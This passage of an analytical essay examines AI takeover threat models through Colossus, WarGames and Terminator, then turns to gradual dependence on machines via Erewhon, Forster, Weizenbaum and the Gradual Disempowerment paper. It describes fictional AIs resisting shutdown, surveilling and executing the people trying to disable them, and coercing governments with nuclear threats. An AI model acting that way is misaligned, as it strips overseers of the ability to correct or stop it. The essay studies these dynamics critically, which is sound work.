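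Cutting the link is physically easy because the line runs outside the fortress. The computers demand the link back, and when the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The computers can also shoot missiles down, but they refuse to do so until the link is working again, so the leaders give in.

Colossus makes the kind of threat Schelling called "compellence", which is meant to make someone act rather than deter them from acting. It also leaves its opponents the last clear chance to avoid a disaster. While the missiles are in flight, the leaders can still prevent the worst by reconnecting a cable.

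In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles once the leaders submit, although the explosions kill thousands. In the harsher film version, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Sci-fi Interfaces notes that the Soviets were already trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time. Schelling's argument for an automatic threat required that the other side have control over itself, but here the Soviet government wants to obey and its technicians are too slow.

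The threat is more believable than a human leader's would be. Unlike the victim in the two-step game, Colossus has no cities or citizens of its own to lose by carrying it out, and the mountain protects it from retaliation. Its makers cannot hope that it will back down at the last moment. The American and Soviet governments have created for themselves the position in which the strategists wanted to put an enemy.

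### The secret meeting and the overload

The scientists next try to act without the machines finding out. In the film, Forbin goes to Europe to meet secretly with Guardian's designer, Kuprin (Kupri in the novel). Colossus learns of the meeting, and the computers order Forbin home and threaten to fire a missile at Moscow unless the Soviet government has Kuprin killed. Soviet agents then kill him.

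Colossus then puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He persuades it to allow him some privacy with a colleague, Cleo Markham, by pretending that she is his mistress, and she carries messages between him and the other scientists. This lets them conspire, but they still have to act against Colossus while it watches nearly everything else they do.

In the film, the programmers try to overload Colossus by feeding it an altered version of an ordinary test program during routine maintenance. The attempt fails. Colossus has those responsible executed outside their workplace, orders that the bodies be left there for a day, and names their replacements.

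Their plan was difficult because Colossus, the machine they were trying to fool, would process anything they fed into it. They also knew it mainly as they had designed it, but it had been learning ever since. An enemy trying to slip a false program into the defence system would have faced the same problem.

The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* has to kill everyone or do nothing, but Colossus can kill a few programmers and leave the rest at work. It needs this option because people still aim its missiles, install its cameras and build its equipment, so a threat to kill everyone for a minor offence would be hard to believe. Smaller punishments let Colossus avoid one of the main weaknesses of Kahn's device, although they leave Colossus's makers no better off.

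### Disabling the warheads

Forbin concludes that the missiles are the machine's only real source of power and also its weak point. In the film, the two governments plan to replace the triggers in all the warheads with fakes over three years. If they succeed, Colossus will still be safe in its mountain but will have nothing to threaten anyone with.

Colossus seems to help the conspirators by ordering both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control, which gives the crews a reason to work on the weapons. The conspirators celebrate, expecting to finish much sooner. But Colossus has also had cameras and microphones put in the silos. In a worldwide broadcast, it announces that it has been watching the sabotage and detonates two warheads in their silos, one in each country, killing thousands.

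In the novel, Forbin and Kupri plan to disable the weapons slowly during routine maintenance. Colossus detects the tampering, sets off the altered warhead in its silo and punishes the Americans further by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. In both versions the machine warns that anyone who tries to disarm it will suffer a nuclear explosion, and it would have treated an enemy saboteur the same way.

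The plan was unlikely to succeed, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose there are a thousand missiles, roughly the number of land-based ones the United States had in 1970, and each replacement has a one in a thousand chance of being noticed. The chance of replacing them all undetected is then 0.999 to the thousandth power, or about 37 per cent. If the chance of being noticed is 1 per cent per missile, the chance of success falls to about 1 in 23,000. The real odds would depend on how closely the risks were linked, since a fake that fooled one sensor might fool them all.

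Disarming most of the missiles would achieve little either. If the crews disarm 990 of the thousand before Colossus notices, it can still destroy ten cities. The conspirators are in effect attempting a slow, secret first strike against their own arsenal, and military planners spread weapons over many sites so that enough survive such a strike to retaliate.

They might still have been right to try to regain control. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the film's moral as that it is better to risk human folly, even a third world war, than to give up our autonomy to machines. Suppose that people who feel this way value life under Colossus at −50, regaining control at +10 and being punished at −100. They should try unless they think the chance of punishment is above about 55 per cent (60/110), the same figure as for the frightened attacker in the two-step game.

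Colossus hides how much it can see, which encourages the plotters to underestimate their chance of being caught. The Soviets make the same mistake in *Dr. Strangelove* by keeping their deterrent secret. If Colossus only wanted to prevent sabotage, it should have announced at once that it was watching the silos. The film suggests that it lets the plot run so that it can punish the plotters in front of the world and make the next conspiracy less likely.

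Jones eventually let people disable Colossus in *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), in which Forbin and a resistance group feed it a mathematical problem received by radio from Mars. It breaks down while trying to warn Forbin of a threat from space that it had been preparing to meet. By then it has ended war and poverty, so people regain their freedom but lose its services and the planet's defence.

### Control, aims and ability

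In the story, people can no longer take back control of the missiles, the computer begins to pursue aims they did not intend, and its abilities grow very quickly, all at almost the same time. A takeover does not need all three changes to the same degree.

The plot depends on irrevocable control. If Forbin could cut the power or disconnect the missiles, he could do so when Colossus made its first unwelcome demand. A clever machine might prevent this by persuading or deceiving people, but that would be a different story. Colossus has the missiles and the fortress from the first day, before it has learned anything from Guardian.

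Colossus turns on its makers because it has irrevocable control of their weapons and also wants something they are unwilling to give. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* has the same control but never tries to rule anybody. A sealed computer that only answered nuclear attacks might kill millions after a false alarm, but it would not order a scientist's death or demand a telephone line, as Colossus does.

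It is less clear how far Colossus's aims are new. SF Encyclopedia says that it "develops ambitions of its own", while Sci-fi Interfaces attributes most of its behaviour to the aim of preventing war, which its makers gave it. Because governments wage wars, a machine with that aim could well decide to control governments, and anyone who might switch it off would be in its way. The blog connects this with instrumental convergence, AI researchers' term for the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and improving one's own abilities.

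The second reading fits the final broadcast better, because Colossus claims in it to have prevented war as its designers intended. But this reading doesn't explain why a machine built only to defend the United States would point American missiles at neutral countries. At some point its aim has widened from protecting one side to stopping all war. The same thing could happen without any rebellion if its makers failed to specify whose peace it should protect. Either way, Colossus can take over provided that nobody can correct it.

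Colossus's growing ability matters least to the takeover. In the film, Forbin marvels that the two computers have advanced science by hundreds of years and produced a new statement about gravitation. Sci-fi Interfaces objects that viewers hear about this intelligence more than they see it. Early on, for example, Forbin's team admires Colossus for switching to a backup when a satellite loses power, which is very simple automation. None of the threats depends on new physics, since Colossus has to notice interference, work out who is responsible and state what it wants.

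A person could do much of what Colossus does. An officer in the same mountain, with the same launch controls and enough food for twenty years, could demand that the government reconnect a cable and could destroy a town if it refused. He would be easier to defeat, since he would have to sleep, could not watch a thousand silos at once and might eventually feel remorse. The machine's abilities therefore make its rule last longer and help it catch the conspirators, but an ordinary person with irrevocable control of the missiles could have begun the takeover.

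Alone, Colossus could have held the United States hostage, but the Soviet Union would have kept its own missiles. Once Colossus allies with Guardian, the Soviet computer, no government with a comparable nuclear arsenal remains outside the machines' control. The *Colossus* essay describes the American machine destroying the Soviet one, while SF Encyclopedia and most other accounts describe a merger. In either version, Colossus's makers lose the one opponent that might have limited its power.

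### Would a government accept the premise?

The *Colossus* essay calls the film's critique "obvious and implausible". It finds the president "bizarrely complacent" about the handover and notes that viewers must accept that both superpowers have made the same irrevocable choice. It argues that a computer clever enough to dominate humanity would hardly have seemed close in 1970. This last objection is the weakest, because the takeover depends little on extraordinary intelligence.

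The objection to the handover is much stronger. Sci-fi Interfaces accepts nearly everything else in the film, including the merger and the murders, but not that engineers would build a machine that no one could unplug. Kahn's experience supports the objection, since almost everyone except some scientists and engineers rejected his doomsday machine. It is also odd that the government hands over its whole arsenal at once, with no trial period.

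Jones's defenders can reply that the plug was missing by design, since a government could regard an off switch as a defect. An enemy would try to reach a switch first, and the president wanted a machine that human weakness could not influence. Sci-fi Interfaces mentions a related argument, that human judgement had produced the Cold War and a machine under human control could not end it.

The reply explains why a government might want such a machine, but not why nobody insisted on a slow switch or on testing Colossus for a year with dummy missiles. A trial might have revealed its interest in Guardian before it could enforce its demands. Handing over only some of the missiles would have helped less. With ten, Colossus could do less damage but could still threaten ten cities, and the weapons left under human command could not reach it inside the mountain.

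The premise is therefore hard to believe in full, but a less extreme version would raise the same problem. A government that hides a command computer, gives it backup power and protects it from tampering makes it harder for an enemy to stop and, to some extent, harder for itself to stop. It can keep a way in for its own engineers, but that makes the computer less secure. In the story, both governments refuse to take that risk because each fears the other. The two machines soon make peace, which removes the reason for sealing them, but by then nobody can open them.

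## WarGames and Skynet: switching off treated as an attack

Nobody can get close enough to Colossus to switch it off, but the operators of the computer in *WarGames* (1983) work beside it at NORAD and could unplug it. They don't because they believe this would launch the country's missiles. The designers wanted a force that would retaliate even after an enemy had destroyed its headquarters, and the equipment they built responds to being switched off by its owner as it would to an enemy strike.

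### The launch drill

John Badham directed *WarGames* from a screenplay by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. It opens in an underground launch centre, where two Air Force officers receive an order to fire and must each turn a key. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, describes how the senior officer takes his hand off his key and whispers "I'm sorry" while his junior points a gun at him. The order turns out to be a drill. Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) reports that 22 per cent of crews across the drill failed to launch.

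John McKittrick, NORAD's computer specialist, wants to take people "out of the loop". Grasso (2016) writes in *Falken's Maze* that General Jack Beringer would rather keep "our boys" in the silos. McKittrick gets his way, and the Air Force connects the silos to a computer called the WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), which constantly simulates wars. People keep the authority to order a launch, since the missiles will not fire without a code.

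The drill supports this change less than it seems to. Either officer can prevent a launch by refusing, so if officers decide independently, only about 12 per cent of them need to refuse for 22 per cent of crews to fail (0.883 squared is 0.78). With a thousand missiles, about 780 would still launch. Even if a Soviet attack first destroyed nine-tenths of the force, 78 of the remaining hundred would launch, and no attacker could consider that safe. McKittrick could answer that refusals might not be independent. Some of the crews who turned their keys may have guessed that it was a drill, and in a real war the doubts that led others to refuse might affect nearly everyone at once.

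Most of the crews obeyed a mistaken order, so they were not much of a safeguard against one, but somebody could telephone them. An officer who hears that the attack was a false alarm may take his hand off the key, unless he has orders to ignore such calls. The equipment that replaces him responds only to the signals its designers provided for.

### What the silos infer from silence

In *WarGames*, David Lightman, a Seattle schoolboy, breaks into the WOPR by telephone while looking for a games company. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. The WOPR's simulated attacks appear on NORAD's screens as real ones. When David asks whether this is a game or real, the program answers, "What's the difference?" According to MEL Magazine, President Ronald Reagan asked his senior general whether such a break-in could really happen.

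Eventually the screens show a full Soviet first strike. Stephen Falken, who designed the program, persuades Beringer to wait until the first warheads should have landed. Three air bases, in Alaska, North Dakota and Maine, then report that they are unharmed, and Beringer prepares to call off the retaliation. But the WOPR is still playing to win, and it starts searching for the launch code to fire the missiles itself.

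In *WarGames*, Beringer tells his staff to unplug the computer. The reply is that the system would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD, and the computers in the silos would carry out their last instructions, to launch. *War Games* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes this reply.

The rule in *WarGames* is fail-deadly, like the one at the imaginary missile base that fires when its hourly signal stops. The designers correctly reasoned that a strike on NORAD would silence it, but their rule treats any silence as a strike, even if the cause is a power cut or a general unplugging the computer.

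Silence from NORAD can be poor evidence of an attack. Suppose that in any year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an enemy destroys NORAD, a 1 per cent chance that a fault silences it, and a 1 per cent chance that its owners shut it down. An enemy would then be responsible for 0.1 out of every 2.1 silences, or about 5 per cent, but the silos would launch every time because they receive the same evidence in each case. In WarGames the inference is even weaker, because Beringer already knows that there has been no attack.

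The designers could defend the rule without claiming that silence usually means war. If they set the silos to ignore silence, an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying one mountain in Colorado. They might reasonably think that a missed attack is the one error a deterrent must not make. A better answer is to have the silos also require a signal from instruments that always detect a nearby nuclear explosion and give a false reading only once in a thousand silences. The share of cases in which a harmless silence triggered a launch would fall from 2 per cent to 0.002 per cent, and about 98 per cent of launches would follow a real strike. Beringer could then pull the plug in reasonable safety. However, an enemy who silenced NORAD with saboteurs, without a nuclear explosion, would escape the automatic response.

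A simpler remedy would be a code to notify the silos that their owner is about to switch off the WOPR. A contributor to TV Tropes, a fan-written site about plot devices, suggests why the designers might have refused one. They would have worried that a Soviet agent could infiltrate NORAD, and decided to lock out its own staff. They were also automating the silos because launch officers could lose their nerve, and they would have realized that Beringer could too, and might shut down the WOPR to avoid firing.

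This suggestion goes further than the dialogue, in which the silos simply mistake a shutdown for a strike, an error that more information could correct. If the designers also meant to overrule a reluctant general, the system would launch even with perfect information about who had shut down the computer and why.

### Unplugging a thousand silos

The blog Computational Complexity makes the obvious objection to the scene that the staff should unplug the computers in the silos instead. A reader replies with the film's answer, that there are over a thousand missiles and no time. The reply has some merit, because even if technicians disconnected 95 per cent of a thousand silos before the WOPR found the code, it could still fire fifty missiles.

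But the staff are short of time only because they are doing this in a crisis. At a quieter time, they could have disconnected the silos one by one, put the crews back, and then switched off the WOPR without harm. This would have taken some money and brought back the 22 per cent problem. Unlike Kubrick's doomsday machine, which goes off whenever anyone tries to disarm it, the WOPR is dangerous to remove only in the wrong order or in a hurry. People seldom want to get rid of a machine, though, while it appears to be working.

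The same reader suggests that NORAD could also have stopped the launch by lowering the alert level, since the missiles accept a code only at DEFCON 1, the highest state of alert. But by this stage the WOPR has locked the staff out of the system, so they can't change the level. A separate switch for the alert level, wired directly to the silos, would have been a simple precaution. McKittrick's designers may have left it out because an enemy who reached it could have disarmed the whole force.

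The search for the code is the least believable part of the plot. The code has ten characters, and the correct ones lock into place on the screen one at a time. With 26 letters and 10 digits, there are about 3.7 million billion possible codes (36 to the tenth power), and testing them all at a million a second would take about 116 years. But if the lock confirms each character separately, finding the code takes at most 360 guesses. Any competent designer would have made the lock accept or reject only whole codes, and the WOPR could then have kept guessing for decades while technicians went from silo to silo disabling the missiles.

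### Wiener's warning about war games

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, described a computer rather like the WOPR 23 years before *WarGames*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Their makers would have to train them on war games, because humanity would probably be extinct before there were enough real nuclear wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival.

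The WOPR learns this way. McKittrick's assistant explains that it estimates Soviet responses, counts the dead and "looks for ways to improve the score". The scoring method matters a great deal. If a war kills 100 million Americans and 120 million Soviet citizens, a program that subtracts American deaths from Soviet ones records a win by 20 million, while one that counts only American deaths records its worst result so far.

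Wiener based his view that people could lose control of such machines partly on draughts programs that learned from experience. These programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that their makers no longer had completely effective control of them. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because a programmer who loses at draughts can still turn the machine off.

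Wiener had a better argument, based on speed. A machine may act on its data faster than people can follow, so they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. For most of *WarGames*, the officers mistake the simulated attack for a real one, so they see no reason to stop the computer. By the time they realize their mistake, they cannot safely switch it off, because the silos would treat the shutdown as an attack.

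Wiener advised people who start a fast and irrevocable process to be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He did not consider a machine whose shutdown would itself cause the disaster, and his advice would not prevent that. A WOPR with better aims would not have tried to launch the missiles, but unplugging it would have been just as dangerous. The same is true of a WOPR that had broken down and had no aims at all.

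### Noughts and crosses

Falken and David stop the WOPR by making it play noughts and crosses against itself, and every game ends in a draw. It finds the launch code, then runs through all its plans for nuclear war and finds no winner in any of them. It calls war "a strange game" in which "the only winning move is not to play", and gives up control of the missiles.

Wiener had used the same example to make nearly the opposite point. Noughts and crosses has a complete theory because it has so few moves that a player can consider them all, but he wrote that war has no such theory. The WOPR can prove that neither side will win at noughts and crosses if both play well, but it can only estimate the outcome of a war, using rules that its programmers wrote.

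A nuclear war is not much like a draw either, because two players who draw lose nothing, while both sides in the two-step game end up at −100 or below. The WOPR learns that no plan produces a winner, but it might have learned something else under different rules. Mandel connects the film with President Carter's 1980 directive PD-59, which critics took to mean that the United States could win a nuclear war. One character complains that the people in the war room believe in "acceptable losses". If they had taught the WOPR to accept such losses too, it might have found a winner and launched.

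The ending also raises a problem for the strategists. The Air Force installed the WOPR because some of its officers would not launch, but the computer ends up refusing too. In the two-step game, the victim does better by doing nothing once an attack has happened, and a computer that can learn may work this out as easily as a president can. An enemy who knew this would have no more reason to fear the WOPR than to fear a hesitant crew. The film does not show how the WOPR would respond to a real attack, so its refusal might apply only to starting a war. But a commitment device has to follow its instructions even when they no longer make sense, so the simple rule in the silos is more reliable for this purpose than a computer that can learn.

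### Skynet in the two films

In *WarGames*, a shutdown would cause the launch system to fire its missiles without any person or machine deciding to. Skynet, the defence network in James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991), fights to avoid being switched off.

The earlier film, *The Terminator*, covers Skynet's history in a short speech, which Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* reproduces. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor about defence computers that were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". He says they became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, not only "the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond. He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch them off.

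In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, Brians (1995), a scholar of nuclear-war fiction, thinks that Cameron borrowed this premise from the film of *Colossus*. Both stories have a defence computer that turns on its makers. Colossus uses a few missiles at a time to force people to obey, whereas Skynet wants them dead and so doesn't need to make credible threats. Reese does recall that the machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies, though Shmoop wonders why they didn't build other machines for the job.

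In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator gives Sarah and her son John a fuller account, quoted on TV Tropes' *Quotes / A.I. Is a Crapshoot*. Cyberdyne becomes the main supplier of military computers and converts stealth bombers to fly without crews, after which they have "a perfect operational record". Congress passes a Skynet funding bill, and the system goes online on August 4, 1997, removing human decisions from strategic defence. It learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and Skynet launches its missiles at Russia.

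The bombers' record is poor evidence for the decision that follows it. Even a thousand flawless flights would be consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent a flight. More importantly, the flights could not show how a computer would manage a nuclear crisis or respond to an attempt to switch it off, because neither had happened on any of them. Wiener had likewise seen that nobody can collect a record of nuclear wars from which to judge a machine.

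Skynet's operators also have very little time to notice a problem. Skynet is in charge for only 25 days, and under geometric growth most of the change comes at the end. If its abilities doubled every day, for example, a week before August 29 it would have had less than 1 per cent of its abilities on that date. Operators could have watched it closely for two weeks without seeing anything to worry them.

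### Russia's missiles as Skynet's weapon

John asks why Skynet would attack Russia, which by then is America's friend. The Terminator explains that the Russian counterattack will kill Skynet's enemies in the United States. Filmsite's *Terminator 2* describes the launch as retaliation for being unplugged, but the Terminator's answer makes it sound more like self-defence, since killing the people who could unplug Skynet might keep it running.

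The film does not explain why Skynet relies on Russian missiles to destroy American cities. One likely reason is that a strategic defence system would control missiles already aimed at Russia, and retargeting them might take time or human help. Skynet needs no new weapon against its makers because it can use the arsenals that the two governments spent decades building.

Russia's threat of a second strike deters only an attacker who fears it, but Skynet wants Russia to retaliate. A more credible threat makes an ordinary attacker more cautious, but it makes Skynet's plan more likely to succeed. If the Russian government reasoned like the victim in the two-step game and did nothing, Skynet's operators would survive and could try again to switch it off. Skynet's plan therefore depends on Russia carrying out the threat that Kahn and Schelling feared an enemy might not believe.

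The Americans could telephone Moscow while the missiles were in the air and explain that a computer had fired them. The Russians would have about half an hour to decide whether to take their word for it, with hundreds of warheads approaching, and might well suspect a trick. Friendship between the two governments would help a little, but it would help more if they had already stopped aiming missiles at each other, because then neither Skynet's attack nor the Russian retaliation would have been ready to launch.

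Once its operators try to unplug it, Skynet has nothing to gain by waiting, so no threat could stop it. Its only risk is that the Russian warheads might destroy its computers. It survives in the film, presumably because its builders had protected it against such an attack.

Skynet is therefore a mixed case. It gets the job because Cyberdyne's computers have been so useful. Reese's phrase about trust suggests this, and Shmoop emphasizes it by blaming the disaster on our reliance on technology. But usefulness does not explain why Skynet is hard to remove. After 25 days the Air Force would still have had its trained officers, and the operators evidently thought they could manage without Skynet, since they tried to switch it off. Nothing in the dialogue shows that anyone designed it to be unstoppable. It stays on because it resists, and it can resist because the two countries already had a deterrent.

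Skynet's makers would have had the best chance of stopping it before they gave it the missiles. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah, John and the Terminator try to stop it even earlier, by persuading Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer who will design its processor, to help them destroy his research. Brians welcomes the change from the earlier film, which treats nuclear war as inevitable, but he calls the indispensable scientist one of the oldest clichés in bad science fiction. Another company could presumably build Skynet, just as the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb. This objection is weaker within the film's story, because Dyson was copying a chip from the wreck of the first Terminator, and a rival without it would have had to start from much further back.

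### A rule in the silos and a choice by the machine

The two machines differ in what stands between their owners and the off switch.

| | The WOPR | Skynet |
|---|---|---|
| What blocks removal | A rule in the silo computers | Skynet's own decision to fight |
| A sudden, complete power failure | The missiles launch | Skynet stops, if nothing else is set to respond |
| Disconnecting the missiles first | Makes it safe to switch off | Warns Skynet, which may launch before the work is finished |
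| What the owners need to know in advance | How the silos respond to silence | What Skynet wants and how much it can see |

By this test Colossus belongs with Skynet, and the machine in *Dr. Strangelove* belongs with the WOPR because it goes off when an event matches the conditions on its tape. The WOPR does resist somewhat as Skynet does, shutting its operators out while it tries to win, but only because the game is unfinished. Falken can change its behaviour by giving it another game, whereas he could not have taught the silo computers anything.

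Engineers can read a rule before they touch the machine. It produces the same response every time and does not adapt while they look for a way around it. Skynet's operators had no wiring diagram from which they could predict what it would do on August 29. Wiener expected learning machines in general to be unpredictable in this way, because their designers lose track of how the machines reach their conclusions.

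The two kinds of obstacle also call for opposite methods. Beringer's staff could have safely switched off the WOPR only after disconnecting every silo, which would have taken time. A slow shutdown would have given Skynet time to notice, so its operators' best hope would have been to cut all its power at once. They would have had to act very quickly, because Skynet was connected to everything and could decide in a microsecond. Cutting the WOPR's power in the same way would have started the war. If Skynet's silos had also followed the rule from *WarGames*, cutting its power would have launched the missiles, while disconnecting them one by one would have given Skynet time to fire.

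## The rival view: machines stay because people depend on them

In *WarGames*, unplugging the WOPR would launch the country's missiles, and Skynet attacks the people who try to unplug it. Most machines that people depend on have no such protection. Anyone with a key to the building could switch them off, but nobody does because too many people would be worse off. Writers described machines becoming entrenched through their usefulness decades before anyone built an electronic computer or a nuclear weapon.

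### How dependence builds up

A government might buy a computer to calculate pensions. The computer does the work of five thousand clerks at a tenth of the cost and makes fewer mistakes. For the first month the clerks and paper files are still there, so the government could return to the old method within days.

Other people then arrange their work around the computer. Parliament passes more complicated pension rules, because a computer can apply them as easily as simple ones. The tax office starts using the computer's records, and the banks stop accepting payment orders on paper. The clerks could no longer take over even if they had all stayed, because the new rules would be too complicated for them to apply.

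Meanwhile the old skills and equipment disappear. If a tenth of the clerks leave each year and the office does not replace them, fewer than half remain after seven years and about one in eight after twenty. This happens without anyone intending it, because in any given year it makes little sense to pay for people and filing rooms that the office doesn't use.

Then an auditor discovers that the computer has been underpaying widows. The minister could switch it off that afternoon, but ten million pensioners, who are also voters, would receive nothing. So the minister keeps it running and promises a review. The computer has no weapons or aims, but the minister who has the authority to stop it would also suffer if it stopped.

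Switching off the machines that pay pensions would cause hardship but not catastrophe, at least for the first month. If people also depended on machines for electricity, food distribution and hospitals, switching them off could kill people within days. The machines' control would then be irrevocable in practice, even though every off switch still worked.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep a system running, even when they could technically stop it, because they have no workable alternative. Fallback systems and retained skills reduce the disruption caused by stopping it. The pensions office could have kept two hundred clerks' skills up by having them calculate a sample of real pensions by hand. But it would have had to pay them every year, with no visible benefit until the computer went wrong, and a minister looking for savings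 would soon have noticed the expense.

### Destroying the machines in Erewhon

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a remote country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. It grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. In the article he urged readers to destroy every machine at once, and argued that if people could not do it, that proved they were already slaves.

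The novel includes extracts from a scholar's treatise called "The Book of the Machines". The scholar fears that machines, which improve much faster than animals do, may one day become conscious, but his argument about dependence does not assume that they will. He thinks that if people lost every machine, including their knives and clothes, and forgot how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. He says that machines gain power over people by serving them well, and that they reward anyone who scraps a whole class of them and puts a better one in its place.

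The treatise convinces the Erewhonians to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that limit after long arguing over whether washerwomen may keep a type of mangle. The civil war over the machines reportedly kills half the population.

The Erewhonians' success counts against the strongest version of the dependence argument, in which removal is impossible. Butler's Erewhonians give up machines they rely on because enough of them want to and will accept the losses. But it helps that they keep everything older than 271 years, which gives them an earlier way of life to go back to, and that mountains cut them off from any neighbour who might have kept its machines and invaded. Even the scholar ruled out destroying all machinery, since he thought people could not survive without it.

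### Forgetting how the Machine works

Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) depicts people who have no earlier way of life to return to. They live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Its managers punish a few dissenters with "Homelessness", expulsion to the surface and almost certain death. But Vashti, the main character, needs no threats to stay in her room, because the world outside disgusts her.

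The story has several examples of how a system becomes fixed. Everybody's bed is the same size, because adding another size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Air-ships fly nearly empty because it is easier to keep the service going than to stop it. The authorities abolish the respirators that people wore to visit the surface, since advanced thinkers consider such trips pointless. Few people object, though nobody can now practise living outside.

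Forster's main addition is that people lose their understanding of the Machine as well as their ability to do without it. Its designers, now dead, left full instructions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, and the better someone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to the committee in charge of repairs, which promises to fix it but doesn't. She gets used to the noise, as people do to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. When the beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the repair system is broken too.

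The Machine stops although nobody has tried to switch it off, and the people in the city die. A machine that is very hard to remove can still be unreliable, and if it fails, its users suffer all the consequences of removing it without having chosen to. The pensions minister should therefore compare the consequences of switching off now with those of a breakdown later, when even fewer clerks remain. Vashti's son Kuno has seen people living on the surface, which everyone believed was impossible. The city's inhabitants had overestimated how hard it would be to live without the Machine, at least for anyone who had learned how, and this mistake helped keep them underground.

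### Computers inside the structure

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot Eliza, applied the idea to real computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the central passage, which Carr (2008) quotes in *Eliza's World*, Weizenbaum wrote that once people have built a computer thoroughly enough into a structure, they cannot take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He admitted that this was nearly a tautology but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into complex human activities may be "an irreversible commitment".

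Schelling was interested in commitments meant to influence an opponent. In the kind Weizenbaum describes, an organisation becomes dependent on a computer without trying to influence anyone, and it may not notice that it has given up an option until it wants to use it.

Weizenbaum also denied that society had needed computers to survive after the Second World War. Government and business embraced them without much thought, and they soon became essential to society "in the form that the computer itself had been instrumental in shaping". The pensions office, for example, needs a computer to apply its complicated rules, but Parliament adopted those rules only because it had a computer. Without one, a few hundred clerks could still pay every pensioner the same flat sum. How hard it is to remove a machine therefore depends partly on how much else people are willing to change.

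Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, replied to Carr by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout Weizenbaum's passage, which still made sense. Printing also became indispensable and irreversible, and Kelly thinks people are better off for it, so he does not find these features alone alarming. He is right that being hard to remove does not make a technology harmful. But it does make mistakes more harmful, and people have more chances to make them with a machine that decides who receives a pension than with a press that prints whatever its owner sets in type.

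### Losing the means to object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument from single machines to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they have always depended on people. American workers have received around 60 per cent of national output for more than a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, much of the reason to look after people would disappear.

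Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue. Such a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it can be less responsive to them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The possibility that soldiers and police will refuse orders also restrains the people who give them. On this view, the Air Force in *WarGames* removes a safeguard as well as a weakness when it takes the launch officers, who could refuse to fire, out of the silos.

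Several pressures lead people to hand more work to machines. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to a rival that does not. An employer can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The law also puts fewer taxes and safety rules on machines than on employees. People stop training for work they expect machines to take over. The clerks in the pensions office left after the computer arrived, but if school-leavers had heard about it ten years earlier, the office might have run short of clerks before the computer was ready and needed it even more.

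The pensions minister could have stopped the computer but chose not to. In the larger process, people gradually lose the power to make that choice. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies can ignore its voters.

The paper argues that the loss of human influence "does not need to emerge from a deliberate scheme or power-grab" by machines, and that it could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its users ask. Remedies in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

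Kulveit and colleagues think that people might remain prosperous while having little say in anything, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. They expect the loss to be permanent and think it could end in human extinction. The incentives alone cannot establish nearly this much. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate work may still keep the right to decide, alternative systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

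The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had given a similar account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected people to keep getting richer for a while as machines took over more decisions, so well-informed people would honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily, a risk that Erewhon did not face because mountains isolated it.

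### Resistance and lost skills

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise against machines that threaten their living. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to lose control at the same time or at the same speed.

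This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth decline, but Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of these machine-breaking revolts were often short-lived. Jedlička also predicts a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and incomes depend on AI, who would defend it much as the pensioners would defend the pensions computer. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with advanced AI might detect and stop a protest before it grew.

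Resistance probably has its best chance early, while employers still need the people who object. American screenwriters could strike over AI in 2023 because the studios could not yet make films without them. But at that stage the machine is usually working well and has harmed few people.

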